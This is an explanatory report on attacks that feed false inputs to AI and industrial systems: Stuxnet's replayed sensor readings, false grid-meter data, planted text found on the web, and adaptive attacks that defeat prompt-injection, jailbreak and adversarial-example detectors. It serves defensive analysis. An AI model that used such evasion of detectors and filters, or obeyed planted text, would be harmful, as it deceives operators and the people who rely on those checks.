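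Whichever sensor registered the cone probably detected correctly that something was on the bonnet. Stopping was sensible, since a car with an unexplained object on it may have hit something or may be unable to see properly. Stopping is usually the least harmful response for a car that can't interpret its sensor data, but it still blocks the street, and anyone who knows what triggers it can cause it on purpose, as the activists did.

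A company could make its cars less likely to stop, but then a car might keep driving with a real obstruction, or a person, on its bonnet. Restarting stopped cars sooner is less risky. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that a disabled car stayed in place until a technician came to reset it, and the activists told Mission Local that company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

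## False sensor readings in power grids and industrial plants

People who run a power grid or a uranium enrichment plant usually know the load on a distant line or the pressure in a pipe only from readings on a screen. False readings can therefore hide damage while it is happening.

The clearest known case, though it involved no AI, is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Antivirus researchers found it in 2010. The main public analysis, Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), combines a study of the code with information about the plant.

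### Stuxnet

Iran's Natanz plant enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, whose fast-spinning rotors can break if the gas pressure rises. The centrifuges failed often, so the plant had a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess pressure. The earlier version of Stuxnet infected the controllers (small industrial computers) that ran this system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it trapped gas in the centrifuges. The operators' screens and any alarm software would have received the recorded readings. The plant's own control program kept running, but it responded to the same recording, and its commands had no effect.

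Langner stresses that only the earlier version used the replay, although many accounts attribute it to the better-known later version, which attacked the rotors' speed. The later version drove the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It suspended the control program during these attacks, so a display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before the attack. Staff in the centrifuge hall could probably have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

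The code is good evidence of Stuxnet's capabilities but weaker evidence of its actual effects. Langner calls the outcome at Natanz "unclear", because nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and the problems that international inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. He assumes, without being certain, that the malware also falsified the calibration of pressure sensors. He infers that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out rather than destroy hundreds at once, because the code monitored the centrifuges closely and broke off before a catastrophe. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years.

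The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant as well as access to its controllers. Langner thinks they got in through contractors' laptops and USB sticks and must have tested the attack on a working replica with real uranium gas. Few groups could do that, though he argues attacks on more common, less guarded plants would not need a state's resources.

### How a grid operator checks its meters

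Nobody at Natanz seems to have had an automatic way to ask whether the readings made sense together. Power-grid operators do. A control centre needs to know the state of the whole network, which in the simplest model means the voltage angle at each substation, since differences between these angles drive power along the lines. It estimates the angles from meters around the grid, using the equation

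*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *x* lists the *n* unknown angles, *z* the *m* meter readings and *e* the meter errors. The matrix *H* describes the grid's layout and electrical properties, and converts any state of the grid into the readings that perfect meters would give. Normally *m* is larger than *n*, so the readings partly duplicate one another.

Software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more precise meters. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between what the meters read and what they should have read if the estimate were right. It reports bad data if

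‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > *τ*,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The operator chooses the threshold *τ* to give an acceptable false alarm rate. If the meter errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each difference is scaled by its meter's usual error, the squared residual follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. This shows how often ordinary errors alone would exceed any given threshold.

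Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a junction on one line, and 60 and 40 flow out on two others. If the meter on the 60-megawatt line wrongly reads 80, more power seems to leave the junction than enters it. No state of the grid fits those readings, so the residual is large. But if the meter on the incoming line also wrongly reads 120, the readings balance just as well as the true ones.

The residual measures whether the readings agree with each other and with the physics of the grid, not whether they are true. If an attacker shifts several readings together so that they describe a different but physically possible state, the estimate moves to that false state. The residual does not change, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this attack in 2009, and more fully in the 2011 version of *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*.

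Liu, Ning and Reiter tested false meter readings in simulations of standard test grids with up to 300 nodes. In the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to falsify only ten of them to set one chosen variable to a false value.

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge two difficulties for the attacker. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. The attacker must also alter the right readings, either at meters in guarded places such as substations or before the data reach the estimator. They add that experienced operators might notice something odd. Their linear model is also inaccurate for large grids, which could limit the attack's effect there.

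Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, doubt that a false estimate would do much damage. Operators commonly run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component. They found that on such grids these attacks are "extremely limited" in their ability to cause physical harm, and that earlier studies predicted overloaded lines only because they modelled the grid's response inaccurately. In the more accurate model, an attacker could overload a line only by knowing the whole system, controlling a large portion of the measurements, and also causing a physical failure somewhere in the grid. This is compatible with the figure of ten meters, because that was the number needed to corrupt an estimate, not to overload a line.

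### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

A more hopeful result concerns attackers who control only some of the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that no method can guarantee to recover a system's true state unless fewer than half of its sensors are false. For almost all systems with *p* sensors, the largest number of false ones that a method can correct is

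⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This gives one false sensor out of three and two out of five.

Suppose a tank holds four metres of water and its three gauges read 3.98, 4.02 and 7.00 metres. The operator takes the median, 4.02, so the false reading does no harm. If an attacker makes two of the gauges read 7.00, the median becomes 7.00, and the operator cannot tell from the readings alone that the majority is wrong.

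An operator with five gauges can tolerate two false readings by taking the median. For example, the median of 3.97, 4.01, 4.03, 7.00 and 7.00 is 4.03. As long as fewer than half the gauges are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest true readings, whatever values the attacker chooses. If a third gauge is false, the attacker can set the median. Adding a fourth gauge to a set of three doesn't let the operator tolerate a second false reading, because two false readings would tie with two true ones.

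False readings are easier to detect than to correct. Even if an attacker makes four of five gauges read 7.00, a different reading on the untampered gauge shows that something is wrong, though not which gauge to believe. An operator who requires the gauges to agree before acting could at least hold off.

The theorem assumes that the system follows known linear equations and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, though the false values can be of any size. The basic model also assumes that untampered sensors have no error. Finding the true state means searching for the smallest set of tampered sensors that would explain the readings, which can take impractically long in a large system. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster approximation, but it may tolerate fewer tampered sensors.

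The tank is also an unusually easy case, because every gauge measures the same thing. In general, a method can correct *q* false sensors only if any two states would give different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Otherwise an attacker could falsify half of the sensors that distinguish two states and make both equally plausible. This explains how ten of the 1,122 meters in the simulated grid could be enough. If only ten meters distinguish the true state from a false one, an estimator using a single set of readings can be guaranteed to correct at most four falsified meters among those ten, however many other meters the grid has.

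The number of sensors can also overstate a plant's protection, because several sensors may share one controller. Fawzi and colleagues treat a working sensor as a false one if its communication link is compromised. If five gauges report through one controller, an intruder who takes over that controller can falsify all five readings. Stuxnet altered readings inside the controllers, so extra pressure sensors connected to the same controllers would not have exposed it. A gauge that someone reads beside the tank would be a better check.

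### Detectors trained on normal operation

Different kinds of sensor can also be checked against each other. If two cubic metres of water a minute flow into a tank with a base of ten square metres, and one and a half flow out, the level should rise by half a metre in ten minutes. If the level gauge shows no change, its reading is inconsistent with those of the flow meters. Writing such rules for hundreds of instruments is slow, so researchers train models on records of normal operation instead. Many of these models predict what each sensor should read, and software raises an alarm when the prediction and the reading differ too much. This is again a residual test, with a learned model in place of the matrix *H*.

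Researchers often test these detectors on recordings from two water testbeds built with real industrial equipment. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes the first, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), as a six-stage treatment plant that can produce five gallons (19 litres) a minute. The second, WADI, distributes water and can take its supply from SWaT. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), the SWaT recordings cover 51 variables over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The WADI recordings cover 123 variables over 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks.

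*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on these recordings. It scored all five with the same rule, so the results may differ from what each detector would achieve with its own rule. The table gives the AUC when the definition of normal was learned from the training data and then kept fixed, and the change in AUC when software kept updating that definition from recent readings. The software paused the updates when alarms were unusually frequent.

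| Detector | SWaT, fixed | SWaT, change with updates | WADI, fixed | WADI, change with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | −0.012 | 0.450 | +0.335 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | +0.073 | 0.458 | +0.316 |
| TranAD | 0.428 | −0.037 | 0.583 | +0.204 |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | −0.002 | 0.886 | −0.063 |
| GeCo | 0.887 | −0.369 | 0.675 | −0.097 |

Most of the fixed SWaT scores look respectable, but four of the five detectors raised too many false alarms to be usable in a control room. Shi and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of the normal training readings. On the later SWaT recording, where normal readings had drifted away from the training data, those four detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of normal readings. Only GeCo, which derives a model of the process automatically, stayed close to the target, at 1.3%. Three of the other four still tended to score attacks higher than normal operation,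 which kept their AUCs high.

Updating the definition of normal helped three detectors a great deal on WADI. But a detector that keeps updating can also learn to treat a long attack as normal. One attack in the SWaT recording lasted ten hours, and pausing the updates did not always stop detectors from learning attacks. With updates, the performance of GeCo, which had not needed them, fell almost to chance.

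Adjusting only the alarm threshold worked better for NSIBF on SWaT. It cut false alarms to 3.3% of normal readings, while the detector still caught 71% of readings taken during attacks. That is a big improvement, but one false alarm in every 30 normal readings would still be far too many for most operators.

Some older studies report much higher scores, partly because they used "point adjustment", which credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags a single moment of it. Shi and colleagues did not use point adjustment.

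### A test at three false alarms a day

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, started from the number of false alarms a control room might accept. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Blakely tested 11 detectors at that rate on a simulated chemical plant and on recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The same artificial disturbances could be added to normal data from both.

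On the simulator, the best neural network flagged about 90% or more of the altered readings in two of the seven disturbances. On the real facility's data, neither of the two neural networks flagged more than 12% in any of the nine disturbances. Four older statistical methods did much better. In seven of the nine disturbances, at least one of them caught essentially every altered reading, though choosing the best of the four each time slightly overstates their performance. The detectors ranked somewhat similarly in the two settings, so a simulator may help an engineer choose between detectors, but it's a poor guide to how many attacks they will catch.

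The statistical methods also had blind spots. One that looks for sudden changes rated a sensor stuck at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy reading always fluctuates a little. A method that compares each reading with its normal level separated the stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. Blakely concludes that a few classical detectors may be enough only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity.

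When Blakely replaced live readings with earlier ones, as Stuxnet had done, the best detector of every type scored 0.00 in both settings. The replayed readings were normal, so a detector that had learned to recognize normal readings had little to detect. In one respect, the test may have been harder for the detectors than a real attack. Blakely altered recordings rather than running plants, so the replay hid no actual malfunction. In a real attack, an instrument that the attacker had missed might show the pressure rising. The test was also easier in that the simulated attacker did not adapt to the detectors.

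### Official guidance on AI in industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure on AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, issued it in December 2025. It notes that predictive models are typically used close to the machinery, for example to look for early signs of a fault, while language models mostly handle business tasks, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

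In voluntary guidance, the agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in.

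CISA also recommends that owners learn how many false alarms a system raises for each real event it detects, and warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The guidance also recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against alternative sources, including vibration sensors, temperature sensors and their own senses, which could expose false readings. The alternative readings must be beyond the attacker's control for this to work, but the guidance does not state this explicitly.

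The second is a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Conventional automation is a good fallback when the AI model is at fault, but it does not protect against false readings if it uses the same sensors. Stuxnet fed false readings to a control program that was conventional automation. Manual control is safer if staff can read instruments that the attacker has not reached and still know how to run the plant by hand, a skill that CISA warns they may lose if they rely heavily on AI.

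## How the attackers' access, aims and success compare

People have already used false inputs in war, sabotage and protest, but other attacks are known only from experiments. In the table's last column, "trial" means researchers tested prepared data on people or software, and "real use" means someone other than a researcher carried out the attack.

| Attack | Where the data change | Access needed | Whom or what it misleads | Independent check | Strongest evidence |
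|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CT scans | Record | Hospital network | Radiologists and software | Repeat scan or biopsy | Trial of the forgeries; interception on real hospital equipment |
| Invented X-rays | Record | A way to submit a file | Radiologists and software | New X-ray of the patient | Trial |
| Planted text | Record or scene | Ranges from an email address to the route of a medical image | Software | A person who looks at the original | Real use on web pages, mostly ineffective; researchers' attack on a commercial assistant |
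| Fake satellite images | Published copy of a record | None | The public | Another satellite's picture | Real use |
| False navigation signals | Signal | Radio range | Receivers, and crews who rely on them | Radar, ground beacons, landmarks | Real use |
| Attacks on driverless cars | Scene or signal | Roadside | Software | A different type of sensor | Tests on real cars; real use of traffic cones only |
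| False plant readings | Record | Plant controllers or grid meters | Operators and software | A gauge beyond the attacker's reach | Real use at Natanz; simulation for power grids |

Most of the real-world attacks have little to do with machine learning. Radio transmitters, replayed pressure readings and traffic cones don't exploit a model's statistical weaknesses, and the fake satellite pictures used AI to deceive people rather than models. Small perturbations, the subject of much research, appear here only in experiments. Planted text is the only attack in the table that exploits a weakness of AI models and that many strangers have tried.

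### What each kind of access allows

Anyone who can reach a road can tamper with a scene without breaking into a network. But the attacker can't control the light, the weather or the angle from which the sensor views it.

An attacker who alters stored records can control exactly what changes. An intruder in a hospital archive can alter one patient's scan, leave the others alone, and know that every later reader will receive the same altered pixels. The hard part is gaining access, unless the victim relies on a copy that anyone could have altered, such as a satellite picture on social media.

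One transmitter can mislead every receiver in range. In March 2026, conflict disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026). The effects can also outlast the signal. Of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, about 10% entered oceanic airspace still broadcasting a code meaning that their position had no guaranteed accuracy, according to ICAO workshop slides (2026). However, spoofing many receivers at once is easy to notice, for example when dozens of ships all appear to be at the same airport.

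Planting text takes the least skill. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some smaller sources and confirmed 15,387 instances of it. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, so most of the text was stock wording. However, planted text can affect only systems that process language, which excludes lidar and the software that estimates the state of a power grid.

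### Is a human reviewer enough?

A human reviewer is a good safeguard when a person and a model would interpret the same input differently. A radiologist can see a tumour even when an attacker has used planted text to tell a model to ignore it, and a driver can recognise a stop sign under stickers. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions and take final responsibility for them.

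Human review doesn't work when the reviewer receives the same false evidence as the software. The radiologists in the CT-GAN trials misdiagnosed most of the altered scans even after being warned, and operators at Natanz would have been watching a recording. The public is even less equipped to judge satellite pictures. Symeon Papadopoulos, a media verification researcher at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that most people have "very limited familiarity" with them and would probably miss a small change.

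The fact-checkers who exposed the Tehran Times picture were also human reviewers, but they could compare it with an older image of the same base. A hospital that expects its radiologists to catch forgeries would likewise have to give them other evidence, such as earlier scans, and time to check it.

### Do attackers need to know the model?

Most of the attacks in the table need no inside knowledge of a model. CT-GAN's forgeries fooled a screening program because they looked like real tumours, and Clusmann and colleagues misled four commercial models without access to their parameters. The exceptions are mostly experiments on driverless cars in which the researchers had complete knowledge of the target software.

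Attackers may need detailed knowledge of the process around the model. Stuxnet's developers had to understand a particular enrichment plant, and someone falsifying grid meters would need to know the grid's current layout. In the Paris case, the suspected culprit had to know which thermometer settled the bet.

Researchers have tended to assume that attackers have more access than they usually do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied attacks on AI with the answers of 271 people who use AI in industry. Every threat model applied in some cases, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is rarely available in practice.

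Network intrusion detectors, which look for hostile traffic, are an example. Many published attacks on them use gradients, which show how a model's output would change with each small change to its input. An attacker can calculate these exactly only with access to the model's internals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such a detector. The paper considers simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, more practical. (An intruder who did evade a detector this way might leave little evidence of it, so the point is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

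### Does laboratory success predict success in the field?

Tests on production cars are the best evidence that attacks that succeed on research models often fail on deployed systems. Attacks that had worked about half the time when transferred from one research model to another nearly always failed on real cars. Poor reproduction of the attacks doesn't explain the drop, because Wang and colleagues' versions of the three attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on research models, close to or above the 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% reported in the original papers.

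Published success rates can also understate how well an attack works. One of the attacks that fooled a car in every run had a published success rate of under 20% when moved between models. Someone using published rates to prioritize attacks would have dismissed it.

Laboratory results on satellite navigation have carried over much better outside the laboratory, probably because the targets are more alike. Carmakers use different sign-reading models, so an attack that works on one may fail on another, whereas civilian GPS receivers all have to accept the same public signal format. Todd Humphreys says that many ships use only the original civilian GPS signal, and that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can interpret any other. A spoofer that works on one of these receivers therefore has a good chance of working on many.

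Real attempts to plant text have been much weaker than laboratory ones. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials of planted text from the web on 13 models. The models complied at most 8% of the time, a rate reached by smaller models reading plain text. When the software preserved the structure of the page, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. In the cancer study, planted text made models miss most of the tumours. The studies used different models, but the web text also reflected less effort, since its most common template only asks for random numbers. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about what a serious attacker could achieve.

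### Why simple fraud and disruption are likelier

Google notes that attackers generally choose methods by weighing the resources required against the benefit. It searched for planted text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that was also the main source for Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and text meant to keep AI systems away. A few instances were crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

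Much of this text isn't criminal. Khodayari and colleagues attribute about 4,000 instances to protecting a site's content, 3,000 to identifying AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulating reputations. The text is also rare, appearing on 9,676 pages in their Common Crawl sample, or about one in every 124,000. Their search and Google's both looked for known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording, and Google's left out most social media.

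Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, it's hard to know whether that means dozens of new cases or thousands. Google expects further growth because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and can make attacks cheaper to run.

Altering a stranger's medical scan to harm them requires access to a hospital's systems, and a second test might undo the effect. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people could instead alter their own scans to defraud an insurer, with a potentially large payout and no physical risk to anyone else. Mickael Tordjman, lead author of the X-ray study, warns in RSNA's press release that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent lawsuit. A claimant has an obvious reason to possess the image and may not need access to a hospital network.

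A forgery does not always have to be good to spread. DW examined a picture of supposedly burning oil fields in Qatar that multiple accounts had shared, even though the watermark of Google's Gemini was visible in one corner.

Disruption is easier than deception because the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong answer. Airline reports collected by IATA (2025) from January 2023 to September 2024 include 25,756 cases of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing, though the true gap may be smaller because crews notice jamming more readily. Few attackers have the money or incentive for subtle attacks, but these remain plausible when a state or another well-funded group has one important target, as Stuxnet showed.

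### What incident databases count

According to the consultancy RockCyber, Stanford University's annual AI Index report lists 362 documented AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near harm from AI systems in use. They cover damage to reputations and rights as well as safety failures, so they are almost no use for estimating how common input tampering is.

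The database's scope is also poorly suited to recording tampering. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* page lists the fake radar picture as incident 1494, but AI helped make that forgery, and it deceived people rather than an AI system. The grounding of the MSC Antonia was much more serious, but the published accounts identify no AI system that caused it, so a database of harms from AI would have little reason to include it.

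Such databases also depend heavily on what has been reported. The entry for the radar picture rests on a single report. The OECD runs a monitor that labels news stories with the help of AI. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Satellite Images Raise Misinformation Risks* classifies the University of Washington's warning about fake satellite images as a "hazard" because the article described no harm. The label is reasonable for the article, but it doesn't establish that no harm had happened.

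Surveys can err in the other direction. OECD's *AI Adoption Drives Surge in Cloud Security Attacks, Report Finds* (2025) relays a finding that 99% of organisations had experienced attacks on their AI systems in the past year. The finding comes from Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. The summary doesn't separate input tampering from stolen passwords or ordinary break-ins, or failed attempts from successful ones.

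MITRE (2026) has added a filter to ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, to separate emerging techniques from mature ones. This should help security teams set priorities, but a catalogue of techniques can't show how often anyone uses them.

### Why an absence of reports proves little

Suppose that *n* acts of tampering take place, and that each has an independent probability *p* of someone noticing and reporting it. The chance of no reports at all is

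(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If there were 50 cases and each had a 1% chance of coming to light, there would be a 61% chance that none did. If each had a 20% chance, at least one would almost certainly come to light. A lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that few exist when people are looking hard for them.

Aviation is one of the few fields where *p* can be estimated, because aircraft broadcast data that reveal interference whether or not the pilot reports it. The ICAO slides give a pilot reporting ratio of between 2.6% and 8.1% for a period ending in May 2026. If this is the share of detected events that pilots reported, it is about 1.3 to 4 times the 2% implied by the estimate that RNTF quotes for spoofing.

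IATA's figures suggest a gap of similar size. Its slides show that the 36,253 interference events often attributed to ICAO came from airline reports that IATA collected, and amounted to 0.77 per 1,000 flights. According to IATA, aircraft recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights from August 2021 to December 2025, or 49 per 1,000. The second rate is more than 60 times the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because the periods differ, a flight can lose its signal several times, and some losses have causes other than interference.

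Counts also depend on when record-keeping began. GPS World reports that India's government told parliament of 1,951 cases of satellite-navigation interference between November 2023 and November 2025. The records start in November 2023 because the aviation regulator ordered airlines to report such disruptions that month, so they can't show whether interference was rarer before.

Evidence of spoofing at sea can go unexamined for months. Ships had been broadcasting false positions in the Red Sea since January, before the MSC Antonia ran aground, but Raymaker and colleagues say nobody had previously documented this spoofing. In less than three months of global data, they found about 31,000 hours of physically implausible movement, summed across all affected ships.

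Hospitals have nothing comparable to these broadcasts. Few check digital signatures on their scans, and a radiologist who misses a forgery writes a report that looks normal. The lack of confirmed cases is evidence against many crude forgeries, since some would probably have led to puzzling biopsy results or contradictory repeat scans, but it is much weaker evidence against a few careful ones.

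## What detection and authentication can establish

If forged scans are as rare as the lack of confirmed cases suggests, most of the alarms a hospital got from a good detector would be false. The same is true of detectors for any rare form of tampering.

### Ten forgeries in a million scans

Suppose attackers have altered ten of a million scans, and a detector catches 90% of altered scans with a false alarm rate of 5%. It will flag nine of the ten altered scans and about 50,000 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 5,600 will be correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, radiologists would need more than 8,000 hours to check them all.

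If *π* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When tampering is this rare, a higher detection rate hardly helps. Catching every forgery would add one true alarm to the nine, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 25,000 false alarms. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate.

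| False alarm rate | False alarms per million scans | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about 1 in 110,000. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) reached a similar figure for software that looks for intruders in computer logs. He assumed a small site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, only two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. He expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

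A hospital could tolerate far more false alarms if each were easy to resolve, for example by automatically comparing the flagged file with the scanner's own copy, than if each meant calling the patient back for another scan.

A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. If an evaluator tests *n* genuine scans and sees no false alarms, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 genuine scans with no false alarms.

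Checking fewer scans can help more than improving the detector. Suppose the hospital checks only the 1,000 scans with the most at stake, such as those supporting large insurance claims, and five of the ten forgeries are among them. The original detector, with its 5% false alarm rate, would raise four or five true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. But the hospital would miss the other five forgeries, and it might choose the wrong scans to check. If the 1,000 included only one forgery, about one alarm in 56 would be real.

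A scan that passes the check is very probably genuine, but mainly because forgeries are rare. If an investigator thought a scan had a 50% chance of being forged before the check, there would still be almost a 10% chance that it was forged after it passed.

### Why tests on known attacks overstate a defence

These calculations assume that the detector catches 90% of forgeries, but the actual rate depends on who makes them. Researchers often test a detector on a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Those attacks may share traits that the detector can learn but an attacker doesn't need. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out that most standard attacks produce images about which the classifier is either unusually confident or close to undecided. Either trait makes an image easy to detect, but other adversarial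 examples need not have them.

A fair test needs an adaptive attacker. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should construct the attack only after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new test.

Defences have a poor record in such tests. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they examined. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples when the attacker did not know about it. It caught none when the attacker did, and evading it required changes to the images that were only 10% larger on average. Those results were for handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker did not know about it, the detector had to flag 40% of genuine images to catch 70% of attacks.

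Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost nobody did this in 2017 but nearly everyone did by 2020. Yet they circumvented all 13 defences they re-examined from leading conferences. Most of the original tests had included adaptive attacks, but these were too weak and were often borrowed from work on another defence.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist planted text, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were separate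 filters that screen text for attacks. The new attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the best filter and more than 90% of the time against the others.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, access to the filters' confidence scores. Few real attackers would have both. But human participants in their online competition, who had only limited feedback, also beat every defence they faced.

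Combining detectors may not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that several weak detectors together were not significantly harder to evade than each one alone.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. If a detector is robust to changes of up to size *ε*, meaning that for any such change it either rejects the image or still labels it correctly, then it is possible to build a classifier that labels images correctly after any change of up to *ε*/2.

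If the detector accepts an image, the new classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original is within *ε*/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image found this way is at most

*ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*

from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

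The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the theorem is a useful test of whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Years of research on robust classifiers have produced modest results, so a claim that implies a much better classifier deserves suspicion. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

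### A recent claim of 99.8%

In October 2026, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, reported detecting up to 99.8% of adversarial examples in chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. Their method adds slight random noise to an image *x* and measures how much the diagnostic model's output *p* changes. It flags the image if

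|*p*(*x* + noise) − *p*(*x*)| > *θ*,

where *θ* is twice the standard deviation of the change for genuine images. The idea is that noise disrupts a small perturbation much more than it disrupts real anatomy.

The 99.8% is the best of 36 combinations of model, image type and attack. The average was 94.8%, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. That is a good result, but in the example of a million scans it would mean about 30,000 false alarms and only nine or ten correct ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer attacks.

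The averages also exclude attacks that failed to change the model's diagnosis, which is partly defensible because a failed attack does little harm. A separate analysis of one model on chest X-rays included the failed attacks. The detector caught 93.8% of them when the model had classified the original image correctly, and 86.1% when the analysis also covered original images that the model had misclassified.

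More seriously, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska cite "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength but report no attempt to craft one. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented relied on the same idea about noise. Its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, which fell to zero against an adaptive attacker. That detector worked on small colour photographs and used a different statistic, so the new one might do better, but there is no good reason yet to expect it.

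To confirm the claim, an independent team would have to attack the finished detector with full knowledge of how it works. Someone would also have to measure false alarms on scans from other hospitals, with the threshold fixed in advance. The chest and retinal test sets contained only 624 and 640 images, far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 100,000. Even a confirmed result would apply only to small perturbations, because a realistic forged tumour doesn't depend on a fragile pattern of pixels.

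In November, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) published less impressive but more credible figures in *Learning to Verify*. Their detector is a second neural network that checks the first one's answer, and they attacked it directly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught between 39% and 47% of attacks of the main type on three collections of ordinary photographs. Against attacks based on a different measure of the size of a change, it caught 62% on one collection and under 3% on the other two, less than the 5% it would have caught by flagging images at random.

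Software that detects AI-generated images can be just as fragile. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that small deliberate changes, not tailored to each detector, reduced the AUC of three such detectors to 0.5 or below.

### What an imperfect detector is still worth

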